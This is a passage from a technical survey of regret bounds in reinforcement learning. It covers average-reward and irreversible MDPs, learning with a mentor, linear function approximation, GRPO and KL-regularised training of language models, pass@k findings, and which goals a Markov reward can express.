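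*REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) replaced the diameter with a one-way diameter, which counts only the time needed to reach the best state. The reliable machine has a one-way diameter of 1. The resulting bound depends on the span, but the algorithm requires an upper limit on the span in advance, and there is no efficient way to run it. Later work restated the lower bound as √(span × SAT), which for the reliable machine is about 32 times smaller than √(DSAT).

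Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, were the first to match this rate, up to logarithmic factors. They estimated differences in bias from the agent's own path. If the agent acts optimally between leaving s and reaching s′, the reward it collects, minus ρ* for each step, is on average h*(s) − h*(s′). For the original machine, a repair leads from B to G in one step with a reward of −2, and −2 − 1 = −3 is the difference in bias. If the agent makes mistakes, its regret bounds the error in the estimate. The algorithm then excludes plausible MDPs whose biases don't fit the estimates. But it still needs a known bound on the span, and choosing the best remaining MDP is computationally intractable.

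Ortner had called it an open problem whether an algorithm could have a span-based bound without knowing such a limit. Boone and Zhang (2024) gave such an algorithm in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, and it also runs in polynomial time. The algorithm estimates the biases from the data, then changes UCRL2's value iteration by keeping the values within the range that the bias estimates allow and capping how much optimism can add to the average value of the next state.

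The optimal rate applies to Boone and Zhang's algorithm only after the agent has run for about span¹⁰ × S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps. In a task with 20 states, 4 actions and a span of 10, that is about 10⁷⁴ steps.

Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, reduced this to span² × S³A steps, or 3.2 million in the same task, ignoring constants and logarithms. Their algorithm, FOCUS, uses variance-based bonuses like those of UCBVI instead of a set of plausible MDPs. It plans with a discount factor of 1 − 1/T, which is so close to 1 that discounting adds at most twice the span to the regret. It also clips the estimated values so that none exceeds the lowest by more than a set limit. If the designer doesn't know the span, FOCUS uses a limit that grows with √T, and the optimal rate applies once this limit is large enough for the true span.

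FOCUS also has a smaller regret bound on predictable tasks, because the bound's main term depends on how much the value of the next state varies along the agent's path. If the transitions are deterministic and the designer knows the span, this term vanishes and the regret hardly grows with T.

When the span is known, the additive term in the bound for FOCUS is proportional to the span. Zamir, Zurek and Chen prove that when it is unknown, no algorithm can guarantee an additive term that grows more slowly than the square of the span. Their proof uses two MDPs with very different spans and shows that no single learner can do well on both.

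### States the agent can't reach and states it can't leave

The diameter is infinite if there is no way to get from some state to another. Sometimes this is only because the designer has listed states that never occur. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill. The state is the car's position and velocity, and designers usually allow every combination within fixed limits, although the car can't physically reach some of them. UCRL2 assumes that a state it has never visited might give the highest possible reward, and that any action might lead there. It therefore keeps searching for states it can't reach, and its regret grows in proportion to T.

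Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops considering that an action might lead to an unseen state once the agent has tried the action more than about √(t/(SA)) times by step t without getting there. This brings the regret back to order √T without any prior knowledge. Fruit and colleagues also show that in such MDPs, no algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without first having regret that grows linearly for a number of steps exponential in the size of the task.

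TUCRL still assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from anywhere it can go. That assumption fails if repairs never work, because a broken machine then stays in B, with a reward of −2 at every step. One fast step at the start has an even chance of permanently lowering the reward from 1 per step to −2. Over 1,000 steps, the expected regret from that step is about 1,500. An optimistic learner will take it, because it has never tried running fast and the data don't rule out that doing so is safe.

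### Heaven or Hell

More caution doesn't solve the problem, because an untried action may also be very good. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In their example, one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which.

The problem remains if we add a safe option. Suppose the operator can run the machine carefully and earn 1 per step, or give it an untested overhaul. The overhaul either raises the income to 2 per step forever or ruins the machine, which then costs 2 per step forever. The data are the same in both cases until the operator tries the overhaul, so the only decision is whether and when to try it.

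If the operator waits τ steps on average before the overhaul, counting the wait as T if it never overhauls, the expected regret is τ if the overhaul is good and 3(T − τ) if it is bad. The worst-case regret is smallest at τ = 0.75T, where it is 0.75T in both cases. Every learner therefore has a worst-case regret of at least 0.75 per step, however long it runs. In a bandit, the operator could try the overhaul once, lose 3 if it turned out badly, and go back to careful running.

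A low-regret guarantee therefore needs some further assumption or a source of help.

### Resets, prior knowledge and a lower standard

With resets, the effects of a bad overhaul last only until the end of the episode. In ten-step episodes, trying it once reduces the total reward by about 30. Assuming resets are available is reasonable for a simulator, but resetting a real robot may require a person to fetch and repair it, and some accidents can't be undone. In *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, Dai (2022) therefore treats a reset as an action the agent can choose, and measures how safely an algorithm learns by counting the resets it uses.

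Prior knowledge can also remove the dilemma if the designer knows exactly which actions are dangerous or can supply a policy known to be safe. The guarantee is then only as good as that knowledge. A prior that only gives probabilities helps less. An operator who thinks the overhaul is more than 75 per cent likely to be good should try it, because its expected reward per step is then higher than 1, but the expected regret still grows in proportion to T unless the operator is certain. At exactly 75 per cent, the expected regret is 0.75 per step whether or not the operator tries the overhaul, which equals the worst-case figure.

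Some researchers instead change what counts as regret and judge the agent only from the states it actually reaches. One such measure, called γ-regret, is

Σₜ [(1−γ)V*(sₜ) − rₜ],

where V* is the optimal discounted value. It compares each reward with what an optimal policy could expect from the agent's current state, so algorithms can have low γ-regret in any MDP. Zamir, Zurek and Chen use it as a step towards their bound on ordinary regret, which works because they assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

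If an agent can't recover, disastrous behaviour can give it a lower γ-regret than careful behaviour. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the machine that can't be repaired breaks on the first fast step. That step earns 2 when an optimal policy would average 1, so it contributes −1. The operator then loses 2 per step, but so would an optimal policy in B, so the γ-regret stays at −1. An operator who runs the machine carefully for ever has a γ-regret of 0, which is worse. For irreversible actions, this standard seems to remove the problem from the measurement without making the agent any safer.

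### Asking a mentor

An agent can also avoid trying dangerous actions by asking someone who knows what to do. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a setting where the only goal is to avoid catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm. At each step, the agent observes a situation described by n numbers, then either acts on its own or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes the risk of catastrophe that each action carries. The regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps minus the agent's. The agent should also become self-sufficient, so the share of steps in which it asks for help has to approach zero.

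To need less help over time, the agent has to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that using advice from another situation changes the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They call this local generalisation, and prove that it isn't enough by itself. For any agent whose questions become rare, regret approaches 1 in the worst case, which means that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

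To see why, suppose that situations are numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one doesn't help in the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps has no advice for at least 9,000 sections, so it can only guess there. With L = 1, a wrong guess in this construction causes a catastrophe only once in 40,000 times on average. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

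The result is much better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite Littlestone dimension, or with finite VC dimension if the situations are also sufficiently spread out. Both dimensions limit how many different patterns of actions the policies in the class can produce. The algorithm chooses among the policies with a form of exponential weights, scoring each by how well it has predicted the mentor's answers. But it asks for help if the mentor has never recommended the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Up to logarithms, the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), so the total extra risk of catastrophe goes to zero. The number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), which grows more slowly than T.

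An agent could avoid catastrophe and still earn very little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the approach to collecting reward in MDPs with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no resets. Regret is now the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, when both start from the same state and then go their own ways. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, the agent is charged for every later step. Under similar assumptions, with local generalisation applied to the transition probabilities, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

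T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms.

The agent acts alone only in familiar states, where a mistake changes the probabilities of the next state very little. In the worst case, such a change could make the agent lose all its remaining reward, at most T. The algorithm's mistakes are few and small enough that their combined effect on these probabilities shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying this by T gives the regret bound.

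The guarantee weakens quickly as n, the number of values used to describe a state, increases. Ignoring constants, the bound after a million steps is about 3 per cent of T for n = 1, but 53 per cent for n = 10. With n = 10, reaching 10 per cent would take 10²² steps. The algorithm also has to recognise unfamiliar states perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major open problem.

A more basic objection is that the agent's regret is measured against the mentor rather than an optimal policy. If the mentor always runs the machine carefully, the agent would learn to do the same, even on a sturdy machine that never breaks. It would have no regret by this definition, although it could earn twice as much by running the machine fast. Low regret also doesn't make the agent safe if the mentor is reckless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no safe mentor exists for a high-stakes application,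 it may be better to avoid the application.

The agent in these papers can't be expected to beat its mentor, because it learns only from the mentor's actions and never uses the rewards. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent does better, with reward that approaches the optimum as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. But this agent has to compute a Bayesian posterior, and the result assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment.

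## Large state spaces and language models

An agent that learns from images or text faces far too many states for the bounds in the last two sections to be useful. There are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹² possible greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

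For numbers this large, a bound of √(H³SAK) is useless. It falls below HK, the most any learner could lose, only after HSA episodes, which is more than the number of states. An agent would also almost never see the same state twice, so counting visits would help it little. To learn anything, it has to apply experience from one state to similar ones. It usually does this through function approximation, which replaces the table of values or actions with a formula that has far fewer parameters.

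### Linear MDPs

The best-understood case describes each state and action by a list of d known numbers φ(s, a), called features. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities are linear in these features:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) θ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) θ_d(s′),

where the agent doesn't know the functions θ. The rewards are either known or linear in the same features. The expected value of the next state is then also linear in the features, whatever the values V are:

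Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) = φ₁(s, a) w₁ + … + φ_d(s, a) w_d, with wᵢ = Σₛ′ θᵢ(s′) V(s′).

The agent therefore has to estimate only d weights per step of the episode, however many states there are. For the machine, d = 2 is enough if the rewards are known. Careful running and repair both always lead to G, so they can share the features (1, 0), while fast running has the features (0, 1).

He, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the weights by linear regression and give less influence to noisy observations. Their bonus is large for actions whose features differ from those the agent has already seen. For large K, the regret is of order

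d√(H³K),

up to logarithmic factors, which matches a known lower bound. With d = 50 and H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound falls below HK after 25,000 episodes, whether the task has 20 states or 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

But a small d is a strong assumption. The earlier factory of 20 independent machines has a simple structure, yet representing it as a linear MDP takes 2²⁰ features, as many as it has states, because each choice of which machines to run fast leads to a different distribution over next states.

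### Why accurate values are not enough

A weaker assumption is that only the optimal Q-values are linear in the features. An agent that knew the right d weights could then act optimally. But Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (2020) that finding a good action can take a number of tries exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a simulator that lets the agent try any action in any state.

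The proof uses the fact that at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but exponentially many can be nearly perpendicular. It assigns each action one of these nearly perpendicular directions and makes one secret action better than the rest. Trying any other action reveals almost nothing about which action is the secret one. The agent can't learn this from the end of the episode either, because the secret action's advantage there is exponentially small and the randomness in the rewards hides it.

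Approximately linear values aren't enough for efficient learning, even if the approximation holds for every policy. *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2019) describes tasks where the Q-values of all policies are linear up to an error of about √(H/d), yet the agent still needs exponentially many episodes. Linear MDPs avoid this problem because the expectation of any value function the agent computes while planning backwards is exactly linear, so regression can always fit it. Learning can also be easier without randomness. If optimal values are linear and both transitions and rewards are deterministic, a method cited by Weisz and colleagues acts suboptimally at most d times over any number of episodes.

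### Writing text as an MDP

A language model's task fits the MDP model exactly:

- the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far;
- an action is the next token;
- the transition adds that token to the text, with no randomness;
- the reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer.

The language model is the policy, since it gives a probability for every possible next token. The Markov property holds because the state contains the whole history. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

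Since the transitions are known and deterministic, a whole answer can also count as a single action. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) point out in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that this makes the problem statistically equivalent to a contextual bandit, a bandit whose best action depends on a context, here the prompt. The problem is still hard because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length. If the model uses tools such as a web browser, the next state depends on what the tool returns, and the transitions are no longer known.

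### Learning from groups of answers

A widely used policy-gradient method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt. It then gives every answer the advantage

A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The group's mean reward replaces the learned baseline of an actor-critic method. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It also clips the updates so no single batch changes the probabilities too much.

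Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer, and gives the right one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = −1.386, p is 20 per cent. If a group of two contains one answer of each kind, the mean reward is ½ and the standard deviation is ½, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p = 0.8 for the right answer and −p = −0.2 for the wrong one. The average update is therefore

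½ × [1 × 0.8 + (−1) × (−0.2)] = 0.5.

With a step size of 1, θ rises to −0.886 and the probability of the right answer rises from 20 to 29 per cent.

If both answers in a pair are right or both are wrong, their advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. The share of pairs with one right and one wrong answer falls from 32 per cent when the probability of a right answer, p, is 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent when p is 0.1 per cent. Larger groups are more likely to contain a right answer, but at p = 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups of 16 would have one.

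### The KL penalty

Many developers also penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. This helps preserve earlier abilities and guards against errors in the reward. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers y drawn from the new policy π. For one prompt, the objective is

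J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))], summed over all answers y,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. If we put this into the objective, the terms with π_ref cancel, leaving

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. The optimal policy is therefore π*, which is proportional to the reference probability times exp(r/β).

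In the two-answer example, this multiplies the odds of the right answer by e^(1/β):

| β | Optimal probability if the reference gives 20% | Optimal probability if the reference gives one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.0003% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.0007% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | 99.8% |

If the reference model gives an answer zero probability, so does the optimal policy, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. But language models normally give every token some probability. With a small β, the optimal policy may almost always give an answer that the reference model almost never gives, though finding that answer during training is hard.

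### What the penalty does to regret

Regret now compares the learner with π* instead of the policy that earns the most reward. If β = 0.5 and the reference probability of a correct answer is 20 per cent, a model that is always right receives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.80, so its objective is 0.20. The optimal policy is wrong 35 per cent of the time and has an objective of 0.41. The model that is always right therefore has a regret of 0.22 per answer (calculated from unrounded values), although it would have none without the penalty. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that an algorithm with logarithmic regret under the penalty may have poor ordinary regret.

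The formula for J also shows that the regret of any policy π equals β KL(π ‖ π*). *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) extends this result to multi-step tasks, where the regret is the sum of these divergences over the states the policy visits.

The penalty can make learning much faster. If the learner's reward estimates are off by ε, a policy computed from them has regret of order ε²/β. After t rounds the error is about 1/√t, so the regret per round is about 1/t, and the total over T rounds is about log T. Without the penalty, the regret per round can be as large as the error, and the total grows as √T, like the sum of UCBVI's bonuses.

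In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave the first logarithmic regret bounds for KL-regularised contextual bandits and MDPs that don't assume the data already cover all good actions. They assume instead that the learner is given a class of functions containing the right one. The bounds also grow with the eluder dimension of this class, which measures how often functions that agree on earlier data can still differ on new data.

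For a bandit with N possible answers, Ji and colleagues found the best regret rates up to logarithmic factors. Regret is of order (N/β)(log T)² if β is at least √(N/T), and of order √(NT log T) if β is smaller. With N = 100 and β = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first rate falls below the second after about 57 million rounds.

These algorithms use exploration bonuses, but language-model training usually doesn't. Wang, Hong and Wang showed in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) that a learner doesn't need bonuses if it samples from the optimal policy for its current reward estimates. The penalty keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might give, so the learner keeps exploring by chance. Their bound doesn't depend on the eluder dimension, but it contains the factor e^(2/β), which is about 55 at β = 0.5 and 485 million at β = 0.1.

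Foster and colleagues studied how much computation exploration requires. Their coverage coefficient C is the largest factor by which the optimal policy raises the probability of any answer. For an answer with a reference probability of one in a million and β = 0.05, C is about a million. Good exploration can greatly reduce the number of answers that need a reward, but every algorithm in their framework must sample at least about C or e^(1/β) answers from the model, whichever is smaller.

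Rewarding individual steps can avoid this problem. Suppose the right answer is 100 tokens long and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9. The model writes the whole answer correctly about once in 38,000 attempts, but with a checker that judged every token, it could reach the answer in about 111 token choices. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, in which the number of reward queries grows linearly with the length of the answer.

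### Finding answers the base model almost never gives

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. A problem that the model solves in 1 per cent of attempts adds little to pass@1, but it has a 92 per cent chance of counting as solved at k = 256.

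*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because among the hardest grade-school problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one answer with valid reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what current training can achieve.

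In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trace the narrowing to supervised fine-tuning, an earlier stage in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. They trained a one-billion-parameter model from scratch. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, while applying it directly to the pre-trained model raised both.

Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. The mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had not been fine-tuned before reinforcement learning, and their pass@k still fell behind at large k. A test with k = 32 may be too small to show the crossover. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write program specifications, reinforcement learning did widen the range of problems that a fine-tuned model could solve. With 256 attempts per problem, the share solved rose from 85.7 to 96.3 per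 cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model had solved.

Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found that pass@1 on grade-school problems rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent and pass@256 from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They took the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge. That seems a fair reading of the initial 94.5 per cent, but it doesn't explain the increase to 96.9 per cent.

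Nobody knows the optimal policy for ordinary language models, so Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small models from scratch on nine million simple text games whose optimal policy can be computed. In one game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice.

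When the base model already switched fairly often, reinforcement learning closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the base model and the optimal policy. When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 such decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned to switch. Training even reduced the hammer's small probability by a quarter to a half, because the key usually works and kept earning rewards. But with four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch.

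Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict which runs would succeed from the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. About 10 such groups gave a one in ten chance of learning the switch, 35 gave an even chance, and 80 gave a nine in ten chance. The exact threshold depends on the model and the training method. If the threshold of 35 also applied to an answer with a probability of one in 1,000, an even chance of learning it would require about 2,200 groups of 16 attempts. An answer with a probability of one in a million would require about 2.2 million groups.

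When success is too rare, several experiments got training started by changing the tasks or rewards:

- Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, used a family of programming puzzles that their model never solved in 128 attempts. Ordinary GRPO made no progress. They then began with partial rewards for each test a program passed and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1 per cent of programs were fully correct. The rate then climbed suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.
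- Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found that methods with denser rewards failed on a graph-search task that the base model never solved. Adding easier examples of the task worked.
- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of the model's ability. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher supplied some of the new knowledge, so this doesn't show what reinforcement learning can do alone.

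Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model sometimes produces complete solutions and whether it has mastered the separate skills they require. In Qu's experiments, models that had mastered every skill could still fail to learn a combination if they never sampled a complete solution. After a modest number of worked examples, they could learn the combination through reinforcement learning.

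Together, these results suggest that training is limited by how often it samples a success rather than by what the model can learn. However, most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and much larger training runs may reach rarer answers.

Training can also make only small changes to a model. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had a base model answer 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models preferred different ones. These substitutions affected about 4 per cent of positions and recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model favour its own most likely answers more strongly brought no consistent gain. With 256 attempts, the combined model solved 67.5 per cent of the problems, compared with 61.4 per cent for the trained model, so training had removed some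 useful variety from the model's answers. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes one remedy, which is to reward the best answer in a group instead of the average.

### From the theorems to large training runs

Language-model training satisfies several assumptions of the regret theorems. Each episode starts from a fresh prompt, so no mistake is permanent. The rewards are bounded, and without outside tools the transitions are known. But nobody can check that a large neural network belongs to the kind of function class the theorems require, and training updates the network in small gradient steps instead of computing the optimal policy for each new estimate. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that theory usually assumes an exact KL penalty and a fixed reward, while training on human feedback uses a clipped estimate of the penalty and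 a learned reward that can become less reliable as the model changes.

The penalty is also often too weak for the logarithmic bounds to matter. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) used β = 0.0001, and other teams use no penalty. If this β is taken at face value, the logarithmic rate of Ji and colleagues would apply only after at least 100 million rounds per possible answer. In the bound for sampling without bonuses, the factor e^(2/β) would have 8,686 digits.

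NVIDIA's researchers also occasionally replaced the reference model with the current one, because the penalty had begun to hold back progress. This changes the policy that regret is measured against. In the two-answer example with β = 0.5, the optimal probability of the right answer is 65 per cent at first. If training reaches it and the reference is then reset, the optimal probability rises to 93 per cent, the same as if β had been 0.25 from the start.

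Practitioners rarely calculate regret. A wrong answer during training does little harm beyond using computing time, so they care mainly about the final model. *Scaling Up RL* tracked scores on held-out problems, the KL divergence from the reference model, answer length, and entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices are. Before training, pass@k can help predict whether reinforcement learning will work. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k generally scored higher after training.

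The closest substitute for regret is the "sampling efficiency gap" of Yue and colleagues, which is the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. For the model that Bangera and Gupta trained, the gap is 94.5 − 61.3 = 33.2 points. But the base model's pass@256 isn't an upper limit, since trained models sometimes exceed it. Compared with a perfect policy, which would solve every problem, the trained model of Zhang and colleagues has a regret of about 0.81 per answer, because it was right in 19.3 per cent of its attempts. Nobody knows how much of that regret a model of its size could eliminate.

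## Which goals a reward function can express

Regret measures how well an agent performs under a given reward function, so low regret is useful only if that function describes what the designer wants. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the field's standard textbook, proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal that the agent receives. If so, a suitable reward function would always exist.

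*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar-sounding claim about intelligence instead of goals. It proposes that abilities such as perception, memory and language arise because an agent needs them to maximise reward in a complex environment. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts and remember where it hid them. The proposal could be true even if some goals had no reward function, because it requires only that pursuing some reward produces these abilities.

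### Three kinds of task

To test the reward hypothesis, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, separate the task from the reward. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and looks for a reward function that will lead a learning agent, Bob, to carry it out. The task can take three forms:

- a set of acceptable policies, each of which should have a higher return than every unacceptable one;
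- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- an ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed length.

A Markov reward depends only on the current transition. Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three forms includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

A designer who wants one particular deterministic policy can always make it optimal by giving a reward of 1 when the agent follows it and 0 otherwise. But a reward function can't always single out a set of acceptable policies. Suppose an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, but any direction will do. A reward that makes both "always go left" and "always go up" optimal also makes it optimal to mix the two.

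*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) argues that the whole ordering of policies matters, because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy. A reward function therefore has to correctly rank the policies that learning might produce.

### A goal that no Markov reward captures

Suppose a machine that never breaks runs on alternating day and night shifts. On each shift the operator runs it either carefully or fast, and this choice doesn't affect which shift comes next. The owner wants the same setting on both shifts but doesn't mind which.

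If the machine starts on a day shift, a policy that chooses x by day and y by night has the return

J(x, y) = [R(day, x) + γR(night, y)] / (1−γ²).

Adding up the returns of the two matching policies, and then of the two mixed ones, gives the same total:

J(careful, careful) + J(fast, fast) = J(careful, fast) + J(fast, careful).

Both sides contain the same four rewards with the same weights, so they are equal. If both matching policies had higher returns than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward expresses the owner's goal, whatever the discount factor. Abel and colleagues use the reverse case, in which only the two mixed policies are acceptable.

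The goal depends on two consecutive actions, but the state doesn't record the earlier one. We can fix this by adding the last action to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the operator repeats it. At γ = 0.9, both matching policies then have a return of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, and both mixed policies have a return of 0. An optimal operator picks either setting on the first shift and keeps it.

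Reward machines, which are small automata that track the relevant past, generalise this repair. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes them as adding just enough memory to make a reward Markov again. In its mining example, an agent has to collect gold or platinum and take it to a marketplace in a prescribed order. The automaton's state records which metal the agent collected, and the reward on arrival is 1 for gold or 1.1 for platinum. Standard learning algorithms then work, but the task has more states. Recording the most recent of A possible actions multiplies the number of states by A, which raises the minimax regret rate √(H³SAK) by a factor of √A.

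A designer who knows the environment can check whether a task needs such a repair. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so requiring the acceptable policies to earn a higher return than the others gives linear inequalities in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues need to compare a set of acceptable policies only with policies that differ from one of them in a single action. Their linear programme takes polynomial time to find a suitable reward or show that none exists.

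They also applied this test to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also arise outside specially constructed examples, although the shares depend on the environments they chose.

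A reward that works in one environment may also fail in another. Skalse and Abate consider the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it does so. In a known environment, the designer can list the states from which the agent can't return and penalise entering them. But the list depends on the transitions, so no single ordinary reward expresses the instruction in every environment. This is a serious limitation for an agent that has yet to discover which actions are irreversible.

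### Five axioms

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories (finite sequences of observations and actions) and of lotteries, which produce different histories with given probabilities. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, the designer always ranks the histories it produces at least as highly as the other's.

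Four of their five conditions are the axioms of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced in the 1940s:

- Completeness rules out having no view about a pair of lotteries. The designer may be indifferent between them, but must be able to compare them.
- Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.
- Independence rules out changing one's mind because of something both options share. If A is better than B, then a coin toss between A and C is better than the same toss between B and C.
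- Continuity rules out infinitely good or bad outcomes. If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. The designer can then set the reward after each step to the increase in u, but that increase may depend on the entire history.

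The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Let t·A mean that transition t happens first and A follows. In terms of utilities, the axiom requires

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on t but not on A or B. A step can therefore shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse their order. The axiom rules out goals for which the past determines which future is better.

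To get from the axiom to a reward, let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. The equation becomes

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A),

which is the usual sum of an immediate reward and a discounted future. Conversely, any utility of this form satisfies the axiom, since r(t) cancels when we subtract u(t·B) from u(t·A). The five axioms therefore hold exactly when a Markov reward with a transition-dependent discount represents the preferences. Bowling and colleagues have also published a formalisation of this theorem in the proof checker Lean.

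The owner of the two-shift machine violates the fifth axiom. The owner prefers a careful night to a fast one after a careful day, so the careful night must have the higher utility, but the owner's preference for a fast night after a fast day requires the reverse.

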